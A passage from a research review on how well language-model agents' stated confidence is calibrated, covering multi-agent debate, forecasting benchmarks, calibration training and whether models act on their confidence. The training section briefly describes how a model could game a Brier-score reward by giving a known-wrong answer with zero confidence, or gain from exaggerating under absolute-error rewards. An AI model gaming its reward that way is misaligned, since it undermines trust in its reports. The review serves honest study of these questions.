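| Phi-4, general knowledge | 80.5% | 83.5% | 83.4% |
| Phi-4, mathematics | 75.5% | 78.5% | 78.4% |

Accuracy rose in every comparison, but the two methods also settle disagreements differently. If the agents still disagree at the end, ConfMAD takes the more confident agent's answer, while the version without scores picks one at random. This difference explains only a small part of the gain. On general knowledge with Llama, the agents' own final answers averaged 78.3% accuracy without scores and 82.4% with scores from output probabilities, and choosing the more confident agent's answer added less than a percentage point.

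Confidence scores may help mainly by preventing the weaker model from lowering the stronger model's accuracy. On its own, Llama answered 82.0% of the general knowledge questions correctly. Its accuracy was 76.7% after a debate without scores and 83.4% after a debate with them, so even the debate with scores added only 1.4 percentage points. On the hard arithmetic problems, no version of the debate matched the 76.0% that Phi-4 scored alone.

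The scores are useful only if the correct agent tends to be more confident. When GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 first disagreed on general knowledge, the correct agent had the higher calibrated score in 67% of cases, compared with 61% for uncalibrated scores. Among the disagreements that remained after a round of debate, the figure was 58% for calibrated scores and 27% for uncalibrated ones, which therefore usually favored the wrong agent. On mathematics with Llama, however, accuracy was slightly higher with uncalibrated stated scores, at 73.0%.

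### One confidence for the whole group

ConfMAD uses confidence to choose an answer but doesn't calculate how sure the group as a whole should be. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, propose a way to do this for two agents that exchange their reasoning once. They first calibrate each agent's confidence. An agent then replaces its first answer with its revised one only if the debate raised its confidence, in log-odds, by more than a threshold chosen on separate questions. Finally, code combines the two agents' confidences, c₁ and c₂. If they agree, it adds the log-odds:

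combined log-odds = ln[c₁/(1 − c₁)] + ln[c₂/(1 − c₂)]

When two agents disagree, the method uses the more confident agent's answer and subtracts the smaller log-odds from the larger. Agents with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7 have a combined confidence of 0.90 if they agree and 0.63 if they disagree, which matches the calculation for an independent adviser.

The researchers tested 30 pairs of open models on yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), college-level knowledge (MMLU), hate speech and two sets of questions about a writer's stance. The table shows results with confidence taken from output probabilities. The F1 columns show the change in F1, a measure of correctness, relative to the better single agent. The Brier scores are for confidence in the final answer, after a last adjustment the researchers applied to every method.

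| Questions | F1 change, ordinary debate | F1 change, combined | Brier, single agent | Brier, ordinary debate | Brier, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | −4.8 | −0.1 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.132 |
| Stance, VAST | −6.0 | +0.4 | 0.215 | 0.221 | 0.203 |
| Stance, EZStance | −8.2 | −0.3 | 0.234 | 0.238 | 0.227 |
| Hate speech | −3.3 | +1.6 | 0.246 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| MMLU | +4.4 | +1.9 | 0.242 | 0.227 | 0.232 |

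The combined method was about as accurate as the better single agent or slightly more so. Its confidence was more informative, and it was better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Ordinary debate hurt results on every benchmark except MMLU, where it did better than the combined method.

Elahi and colleagues also reran ConfMAD and found that it did about as badly as ordinary debate on the four other datasets, with F1 falling by 3.4 to 7.9. This is hard to reconcile with Lin and Hooi's consistent gains. The results may differ because a writer's stance is more open to interpretation than a mathematics problem, or because Elahi and colleagues used different, mostly smaller models.

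Adding log-odds assumes that the two agents provide independent evidence. The combined confidences were too high, so Elahi and colleagues multiplied the combined log-odds by a discount w, again chosen on separate questions. The best w was below 1 in 118 of 120 tests, with a median of 0.65. With w at 0.65, two agreeing agents with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7 have a combined confidence of 0.81, so the second agent adds almost nothing. For confidences from output probabilities, the discount cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.100 to 0.055.

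The discount can't measure dependence precisely, because multiplying the log-odds by a number below 1 corrects overconfidence from any source. The method probably adds some overconfidence itself, since it switches to a revised answer when the agent's confidence has risen and so tends to select answers whose confidence is too high by chance. The agents had also read each other's reasoning, so the discount can't separate dependence that came from the debate from dependence that existed before it.

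### Belief in a network of 48 agents

Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) studied larger groups in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, using a simulation called CoevolveSim. It connects 48 agents in a network and gives them a medical statement, such as the true claim that doctors use terbutaline to treat asthma or the false claim that they use ethinylestradiol for a dry cough. Each agent classifies the statement as correct, incorrect or neither, and the researchers read its belief from the output probabilities of the three options. In each of ten further rounds, the agent receives a summary of how many neighbours agree, disagree or are unsure, which includes the neighbours' professional roles but not their reasons. The prompt doesn't include the agent's own previous belief.

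The researchers ran 2,560 simulations, covering 20 statements, 32 networks and four kinds of population. The generalist was Llama 3.1 8B, and the 14 specialists were models of the same size and family with extra training in fields such as medicine, chemistry or computer security. Consensus is the share of agents that hold the most common verdict.

- Identical generalists with the same role began in complete agreement, and their consensus hardly changed.
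- Generalists with random roles, such as chemist or mathematician, revised their beliefs about twice as much and often reversed themselves. Consensus rose by only 3 or 4 points, but 65% of these runs had begun in complete agreement and could not rise further.
- In a mixture of generalists and specialists with random roles, consensus began at 70% on average and rose by 17 to 19 points.
- Giving the specialists roles that matched their training had no detectable effect on consensus.

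Giving agents different roles in the prompt therefore does little to vary their opinions, whereas training them further on different material creates real disagreement. Some agents in the mixed populations were consistently slightly more influential than others. Differences between agents accounted for 5.8% of the variation in influence with random roles and 2.9% with matched ones. The shape of the network also had a small effect.

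Savcisens and colleagues could predict the path of consensus well from each agent's current verdict and the share of each verdict in the whole population. The population shares worked slightly better than the verdicts of an agent's neighbours, even though each agent could see only its neighbours. In mixed populations, knowing which model an agent ran on also helped to predict its final verdict.

The consensus measure ignores accuracy, so a population that agreed that ethinylestradiol treats a dry cough would score as highly as one that rejected the claim. Since the agents exchange verdicts without reasons, the simulation also can't show whether good arguments spread better than bad ones.

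### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

The identical generalists in CoevolveSim are an extreme case of dependence. Because all 48 received the same prompt and the researchers read their beliefs without random sampling, they had to agree, and their unanimity provided no more evidence than one agent's opinion.

Random sampling makes copies of a model disagree sometimes, but it doesn't give them different knowledge. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. On 70% of them, it has a 90% chance of being right, and on the other 30%, where its training favors the wrong answer, only a 10% chance. Its overall accuracy is 66%. When five copies all agree, they are right only 70% of the time, compared with 97% for five independent sources of the same accuracy, because the copies are usually wrong on the same questions. Adding more copies wouldn't help, which is the limit on voting described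 earlier.

Different models can share errors too, if they learned from the same web pages or one learned from the other's output. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.8 in its answer to a yes-or-no question, and a second model, also right 80% of the time, agrees. If their errors are independent, the credence should rise to 0.94. If the second model instead agrees with 90% of the agent's correct answers and repeats 60% of its mistakes, it is still right 80% of the time. But its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the credence should rise only to 0.86. Disagreement should lower the credence to 0.50 in both cases, so the shared errors in this example weaken only the evidence from agreement.

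A designer deciding how much weight a model should give another model's agreement needs to know how often the second model repeats the first one's mistakes. Researchers can measure this on questions with known answers, but they can't infer it from each model's accuracy or calibration alone. The models have to answer before they read each other's work, or the measurement will mix errors learned in training with errors picked up in the debate.

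## How well stated confidence matches the truth

An agent's beliefs can be coherent, stable and hard to argue away, and still be wrong. Testing whether its confidence is accurate requires gathering many claims that it held at about 0.8 and checking whether about 80% of them were true. Most researchers test the confidence a model states in its own answers to questions with known answers, because these are easy to mark.

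### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram shows calibration as a graph. Researchers sort an agent's claims into bins by confidence, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and plot each bin's average confidence against the share of its claims that were true. A calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident agent's points lie below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin counting in proportion to its number of claims:

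ECE = Σ (claims in bin / all claims) × |average confidence in bin − share true in bin|

Suppose two agents estimate the probability that each of ten suppliers will deliver on time, and six do. Both agents are coherent, because their probabilities for "on time" and "late" add up to 1 for each supplier.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in "on time" | 0.9 for five suppliers, 0.7 for the other five | 0.6 for all ten |
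| Actually on time | four of the first five, two of the others | six of ten |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Agent A is overconfident. Agent B is perfectly calibrated and has the better Brier score, but only A's numbers would help a buyer choose, since the suppliers that A preferred delivered on time twice as often as the rest. The Brier score combines these two qualities, and it can be split into three parts:

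Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

The calibration error is like the ECE but uses squared distances. Discrimination is the average squared difference between the share of claims that are true in each bin and the share that are true overall, so it is large when the agent's confidence separates true claims from false ones. Uncertainty is t(1 − t), where t is the overall share true, and depends only on the questions. The split is exact if all claims in a bin have the same confidence. For agent A it gives 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.25, and for agent B it gives 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Changing A's confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 and from 0.7 to 0.4 would remove the calibration error and lower its Brier score to 0.20.

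Many studies measure discrimination with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Agent A's AUROC is 0.71 and agent B's is 0.50, the same as guessing. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't measure calibration.

Ten claims are far too few to test calibration properly. If a perfectly calibrated agent states 0.9 confidence in each of five independent claims, it has a 41% chance of getting at least one wrong.

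### A model that forecasts its own success

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state the chance for each. The model then worked on them for up to three weeks. The researchers removed 13 problems, mostly because someone had already solved them or their statements were defective. They checked the successful solutions with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

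| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model predicted it would solve about 54 of the 87 remaining problems, but it solved 9. Its ECE was 0.51 and its Brier score was 0.351, far worse than the 0.093 it would have scored by giving every problem a 10% chance. Splitting the Brier score by the bins in the table gives roughly 0.27 for calibration error, 0.01 for discrimination and 0.09 for uncertainty. The AUROC was 0.714, so the stated chances still helped in deciding what to try first. The model solved 23.5% of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and 7.1% of the others.

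Some of this overconfidence comes from the way the model chose the problems. Anyone who picks the tasks that look most solvable will pick some only because they overestimated their chances. Problems chosen by someone else might have produced less overconfidence.

### Calibration varies with the questions

Studies from the early 2020s showed that language models' stated confidence carries some information but usually exceeds their accuracy. Newer models can do much better, depending on what researchers ask them.

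*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 on proof tasks, and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. But on *MSQA* (2026), a set of factual questions rooted in many languages and cultures, GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.34 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.39. Most models there were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they claimed over 90% confidence. A designer therefore can't assume that a model's calibration on one task applies to every belief in an agent's record.

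Calibration also differs between models answering the same questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers fell in the top confidence bin, where its stated confidence was about 98% and its accuracy about 82%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave fifteen models 200 private multiple-choice questions, including calculations, puzzles about moving objects and questions that nobody could answer without having been there. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, and Claude tended to be underconfident. A human volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from someone who guesses at random and says 25%, and the worst, Gemini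 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a lower Brier score as better calibration, but the score also improves when a model simply gets more answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.827 would have earned it 0.143. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, and a constant 0.705 would have earned 0.208. The volunteer's varying confidence cut that score in half, while Gemini's cut its own by only 28%. On this measure the volunteer knew better which answers to trust, though one person is a thin basis for comparing models with people.

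### Stated confidence, output probabilities and repeated answers

Researchers have disagreed for years about which source of confidence is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) cites one earlier study that favoured stated confidence over output probabilities, one that favoured output probabilities for less common questions, and one that favoured agreement among repeated answers.

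Their own experiment explains part of the disagreement. They took answers from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and measured the probability of the same answer after different prompts. The output probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. The average output probability also rose from 0.149 to 0.732, which turned underconfidence into overconfidence. Changing the prompt clearly reversed which measure had the better AUROC in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Most of the shift came from the instructions in the prompt, and it also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

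Kim and Kang also found that when they supplied an answer and asked only for its probability, the models barely distinguished a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. This weakness matters for belief records because an agent has to make the same kind of judgment when it records claims made by others.

Stated confidence seems more useful in larger models that work on a problem for many steps. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters on research questions that required web searches. The agents stated their confidence at every step. The confidence they stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85 and beat every measure based on output probabilities in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

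For two of the models, the researchers also ran each question eight times and measured how much the answers agreed. Agreement predicted correctness less well than stated confidence did on the two web-browsing benchmarks, despite requiring eight times as many runs. It did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, with an AUROC of 0.822 against 0.744 for one model and 0.783 against 0.763 for the other.

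*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, and that the spread of their output probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does.

### Confidence before, during and after a task

The good results from Li and colleagues apply only to finished work. Halfway through a research task, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70. The agents often switched lines of search, on average 8.5 times per run on the benchmark BrowseComp, so low confidence might refer to a lead the agent was about to drop. At the last step, confidence was 15 points above its earlier average in runs that succeeded and 6 points below it in runs that failed.

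Confidence estimates don't always improve once a task is finished. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A coding agent tried to solve each task, and a second agent running on the same model estimated its chance of success. The table gives the average estimate at each stage, with the AUROC in brackets.

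| Model and share of tasks solved | 25% through | Halfway | 75% through | Finished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | 67% (0.53) | 63% (0.51) | 47% (0.53) | 73% (0.58) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | 87% (0.49) | 80% (0.64) | 67% (0.64) | 77% (0.51) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | 58% (0.62) | 37% (0.52) | 17% (0.52) | 61% (0.55) |

Between the halfway and three-quarter points of a run, GPT's ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19, but its AUROC hardly changed. The model lowered all its estimates, which brought them closer to the true success rate, but they still didn't show which runs would fail. Claude's confidence fell more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points).

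Estimates made before any code existed had AUROCs of 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude, slightly higher than estimates made after seeing the finished code. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes the reviewer more confident and draws its attention away from how hard the task is. In one case, an agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because the exact name of a browser setting was uncertain. A reviewer that saw the finished code estimated 82%, but the code failed.

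A research agent may judge its final answer better because it can often check a candidate against every clue in the question, whereas the code reviewers couldn't run any tests. If this explanation is right, an agent's confidence becomes more accurate over rounds when later rounds let it check its answer, and more text about the same problem is not enough.

### Forecasts compared with human experts

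Forecasting questions are a harder test because nobody can have seen the answers in advance. In summer 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. On questions generated from data such as share prices, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

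The human baseline in this comparison is weak. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, so it has to adjust for the difficulty of questions that the superforecasters never saw. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark's market scores, points out that the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count for as much in their overall score as 521 non-market questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that with new entries every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human mark by luck. That objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a financial interest in doubting the result.

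Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem by having professionals and bots answer the same questions each season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a negligible margin (p = 0.935). The margin was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

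These results are weak evidence about whether the confidence a single model writes in a belief record is well calibrated. The leading systems may combine several models, retrieve fresh information and correct their probabilities before submitting them. Their scores also mix calibration with discrimination, so two forecasters with equal scores may not be equally well calibrated.

They also concern ordinary questions about whether something will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. An agent needs conditional credences to know how much a piece of evidence should change its confidence.

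### Rescaling and averaging

Platt scaling corrects an agent's confidence after the fact. It fits two numbers, a and b, to past claims with known outcomes, and then computes

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds.

For agent A and its ten suppliers, the correction with a = −1.53 and b = 1.33 turns 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.7 into 0.4. Because b is positive, the correction keeps all claims in the same order and so can't change the AUROC. It also works on scores that were never probabilities, so a designer with enough recorded outcomes could use a version of it to turn BeliefMem's ranking values into credences.

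Rescaling can help a lot when a model is badly overconfident. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, Platt scaling cut the ECE of GPT's reviews of finished code from 0.42 to 0.01. The error would probably be larger on new tasks, since chance alone moves the success rate on 100 tasks by about 5 points. The reviews also remained nearly useless for picking out bad code. Telling GPT to search for bugs before it gave an estimate only reduced the ECE to 0.30. This instruction lowered confidence in good and bad code by almost the same amount, so rescaling did the same job better. For Gemini and Claude, the instruction lowered confidence more in code that failed, which rescaling could not have done, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

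Forecasting bots start out better calibrated and gain less from correction. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus results and outside research, reports that Platt scaling improved the bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, and that another group's system improved from 0.0999 to 0.0934. How well a correction works depends on how closely the new questions resemble those used to fit it. For example, a correction fitted to GPT-5.2's proofs would leave the model very overconfident about unfamiliar cultures.

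Averaging several runs removes a different kind of error, the variation between runs. For any claim, the average Brier score of several forecasts equals their variance plus the Brier score of their mean. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 for a true claim score 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.13, while their mean of 0.7 scores 0.09. Murphy's forecaster averages five runs for this reason. Averaging doesn't remove an error that every run shares, so if every run gives a false claim 0.9, the average is still 0.9.

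Averaging helps most when the forecasts differ for independent reasons. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model assess the same answer repeatedly and found only modest gains from averaging, because its assessments were usually close together. Adding forecasters indiscriminately can also make the combined forecast worse. In the tournament that Wilson describes, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question, far more than the team of the best ten did.

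### Training with a proper scoring rule

A scoring rule is proper if an agent gets the best expected score by reporting its actual credence. The Brier score is proper, so paying people according to their scores encourages them to report honestly. Payment doesn't motivate a language model, but reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded outputs more likely whether or not the model has motives.

Suppose a model's answer has a probability p of being right, and the model states a confidence c. If the reward is 1 minus the squared error between c and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), stating c instead of p lowers the expected reward by (c − p)². If the reward uses absolute error instead, exaggeration can raise the expected reward. When p = 0.6, for example, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.52, while stating 1 gives 0.60. The ordinary reward for reasoning models, 1 for a right answer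 and 0 for a wrong one, doesn't depend on stated confidence.

A model trained on the Brier score alone could cheat by giving an answer it knows to be wrong with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues prevent this by adding the ordinary reward for a right answer. In their method, called RLCR, the expected reward is the chance of being right minus the expected squared error:

p − [p(1 − p) + (c − p)²] = p² − (c − p)².

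The model does best by setting c to p and choosing the answer with the highest p. Some proper rules don't always favor that answer. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an answer with an even chance of being right, given with honest confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several paragraphs, and also tested it on six other sets of questions.

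| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model trained to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

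A model that claimed certainty every time would get the results in the second row. RLCR nearly eliminated the error on the kind of question it was trained on, with almost no loss of accuracy. On other questions, an average error of 21 points remained, and the model's confidences in competing answers still added up to more than 1. Part of the benefit came from having the model analyze its uncertainty in writing before stating its confidence. Without this step, the trained model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09.

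*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, applies the reward to agents, scoring the confidence at every step against the outcome of the whole task. In a text game of household chores, training cut a small agent's ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering its success rate.

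The agent mostly learned to recognize tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which an agent would need to do to know when to start again. Hathidara also found that training a shopping agent with absolute error worked about as well as training it with proper scoring rules. But he measured this by AUROC, which doesn't penalize exaggerated confidence if the confidence values are ranked correctly.

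### Claims that nobody can check

All these measures and remedies require known correct answers. *Position* (2026), a paper about training models to be self-consistent, notes that a model can't work out its own accuracy without some external source of truth. No such source is available for claims such as "eating meat is wrong" or "free will exists". If these claims are true or false, an agent's credences in them may be well or badly calibrated, but nobody can draw a reliability diagram to check. If, as some views hold, the claims are neither true nor false, there is no frequency of truth for the credences to match.

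A designer could replace a claim that can't be checked with one that can, such as "most moral philosophers would accept this argument" or "I will still hold this view after reading the five best objections". An agent can be calibrated about both of these, but they are different from the original claim. An agent could predict philosophers' opinions perfectly without knowing whether the philosophers are right.

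Good calibration on factual questions is also poor evidence of good calibration on ethical ones. RLCR's calibration error grew from 3 points on one set of factual questions to 21 on others, and ethical questions differ from factual ones more than those sets differ from each other.

Overconfidence can sometimes be proved without knowing which claims are true. Suppose ten agents defend ten incompatible theories of free will, each with a credence of 0.9 in its own. At most one theory is true, so at least nine of the ten claims are false. This doesn't show which agents should lower their credence, or what the right credences are.

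Having agents debate such questions doesn't solve the problem, because surviving a debate is evidence for a claim only to the extent that true claims survive more often than false ones. Suppose half of all claims entering a debate are true, and 80% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones survive. Then 57% of the surviving claims are true, and an agent that raises its confidence in each of them to 0.8 is overconfident by 23 percentage points. If the judge rewards eloquence, or the debaters share a blind spot, false claims may survive just as often as true ones.

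On questions with known answers, researchers can measure how often true and false claims survive debate, and so work out how much survival should change an agent's confidence. The debates that Choi and colleagues ran give little reason for optimism, since the debaters' average accuracy stayed flat or fell on most sets of questions. On moral questions, nobody can measure either survival rate. An agent could honestly record that a moral claim has survived ten debates, but it couldn't tell from that count whether to store a confidence of 0.6 or 0.9.

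## Whether agents act on the beliefs they state

An agent's stated confidence can be well calibrated and still have no influence on what the agent does. A purchasing agent might store "this supplier is reliable, 0.9" and be right about 90% of such claims, yet order only from other suppliers. The mismatch was milder in the flight task of Qiu and colleagues, where the models generally recommended worse flights than they would have by following their own ratings of the user's preferences.

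Errors can enter at several points between what an agent observes and what it does, and researchers can test each link separately.

| Link | Test |
|---|---|
| From observation to internal estimate | Train a probe to read a hidden fact from the model's activations, and compare its output with the truth |
| From internal estimate to stated belief | Ask the model for the same fact in words, and compare the answer with the probe's |
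| From belief to action | Calculate the best action given the belief and compare it with the action taken, or change the belief and see whether the action changes |

A model can act on an estimate without stating it as a belief. When it does state a belief, it may produce the stated number and the action through different processes.

### An agent that refuses a good bet

Suppose an agent says it is 0.9 confident that a supplier will deliver on time, but then refuses to pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the delivery is on time. The ticket is worth 90 cents at the agent's stated confidence, so the agent has turned down an expected profit of 20 cents.

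The agent may act on a credence of 0.6 and overstate it when asked. Or the stated 0.9 may be its real credence and the fault may lie in its planning, because it compared the price and the payout wrongly or has learned to refuse bets whatever the odds. There may also be no single belief behind both the statement and the choice, if the model produces a fresh answer each time it is asked about its confidence or offered a bet.

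A series of offers at different prices can distinguish these explanations, though a single refusal can't. If the agent buys the ticket at any price below 60 cents and refuses above that, however the offer is worded, it is acting on a steady credence of about 0.6 and the 0.9 is a misreport. If it refuses even at 5 cents, it is probably avoiding bets altogether. If its cut-off price varies widely when only the wording changes, there is little reason to attribute any one credence to it.

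The test is sharper with a second ticket that costs 20 cents and pays $1 if the supplier is late. An agent maximizing its expected winnings should buy the first ticket if its credence in punctual delivery is above 0.7, and the second if its credence is below 0.8. Every credence falls into at least one of these ranges, so an agent that refuses both tickets isn't maximizing its expected winnings, whatever its credence. Its refusal of the first ticket is therefore no evidence that its stated credence of 0.9 was false.

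### Penalties for wrong answers

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, built a similar choice into ordinary question answering. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and abstaining earns nothing. A model with confidence c expects c − (1 − c)λ points from answering, so it should answer only if

c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

A penalty of 7/3 gives a threshold of 0.7, the same as the first ticket. A penalty of 10 raises it to 0.91, and a penalty of 100 to 0.99.

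The models abstained hardly more often as the penalty rose. The table gives results for four of them on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The last column shows what each model would have scored if code had applied the threshold to its stated confidence. Scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that fit it | Score, model's choices | Score, code's choices |
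|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 0.76 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 0.94 | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

These models accepted bets that were bad according to their own confidence levels. Instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

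Wang and colleagues conclude that models often know how uncertain they are but fail to use that knowledge. The failure to use stated confidence is well supported, but it is doubtful that the models know their uncertainty on these questions, because the ten models listed had calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85. Abstaining on every question would have scored 0, which is better than the code's choices scored for any of the ten. Most of the improvement may therefore come from answering fewer questions. Wang and colleagues also fault the models for stating the same confidence whatever the penalty, but this is correct, because a penalty changes whether an answer is worth giving, not how likely it is to be right.

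The penalties were also imaginary. A model that ignores them may be bad at planning, or may just not treat points in a prompt as something to maximize.

### Abstaining below a given threshold

Models behaved much more consistently in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first measured four models' confidence from output probabilities on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, without mentioning that the models could abstain. They then told the models to answer only if they were more than T% confident, with T ranging from 0 to 100. The models abstained more as T rose and less as their earlier confidence rose.

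For GPT-4o, the researchers fitted a formula for the threshold at which the model was equally likely to answer and to abstain:

T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

When GPT-4o is 80% confident, it is equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of 46%, but this should happen at 80%. At 90% confidence, it happens at 64%, so GPT-4o would abstain slightly more than half the time if told to answer whenever it was more than 70% confident. This is close to the refused bet, although the confidence here comes from output probabilities and not from a statement. Because GPT-4o's choices vary systematically with both its confidence and the threshold, excessive caution explains the refusals better than a lack of belief does.

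These models may have done better than the ones Wang and colleagues tested because the prompt gave them the threshold, so they didn't have to work it out from a penalty. But the result depended on the prompt's wording. Gemma 3 27B hardly ever abstained under the first wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in an earlier phase. The experiment therefore shows that some models can use their confidence to decide when to answer, not that models usually do.

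The researchers also added patterns associated with high or low confidence to Gemma's activations. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest low-confidence pattern and 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence one. The patterns clearly affect whether Gemma abstains, but it is less clear that they represent confidence. The researchers derived them from questions with a large or small gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the patterns may also contain an inclination to abstain.

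### What the stated number predicts

Kumaran and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence in words. These ratings were worse than output probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they helped predict abstention even after accounting for output probabilities.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence predicts what it later does with its answer. A model answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstention. Later it saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or withhold it. Across four models and two sets of questions, the verbal ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with a median AUROC difference of 0.13. For output probabilities, the median difference was 0.02.

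Ratings would predict decisions somewhat better than correctness even if they were honest but noisy estimates of the truth. If a model withholds every answer it has rated below 0.6, its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, however poorly they predict correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that the output probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness. Ratings also predicted decisions better than correctness in four reasoning models.

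He concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer. If so, agreement between an agent's words and actions is weak evidence that either is right. An agent that states 0.9 confidence and then buys the 70-cent ticket may be making the same mistake in both cases.

### Beliefs and moves in games

Games allow researchers to test the whole chain, because they know the hidden facts that the model has to infer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* used three:

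- In repeated matrix games, two players each choose action A or B, and a table gives the payoffs. The model has to infer how often its opponent plays each action.
- In a simplified three-player poker game, each player holds one of 20 cards and has to guess the others' cards from their bets.
- In The Chameleon, every player but one knows a secret word, and each gives a one-word clue. The others try to identify the player who doesn't know the word.

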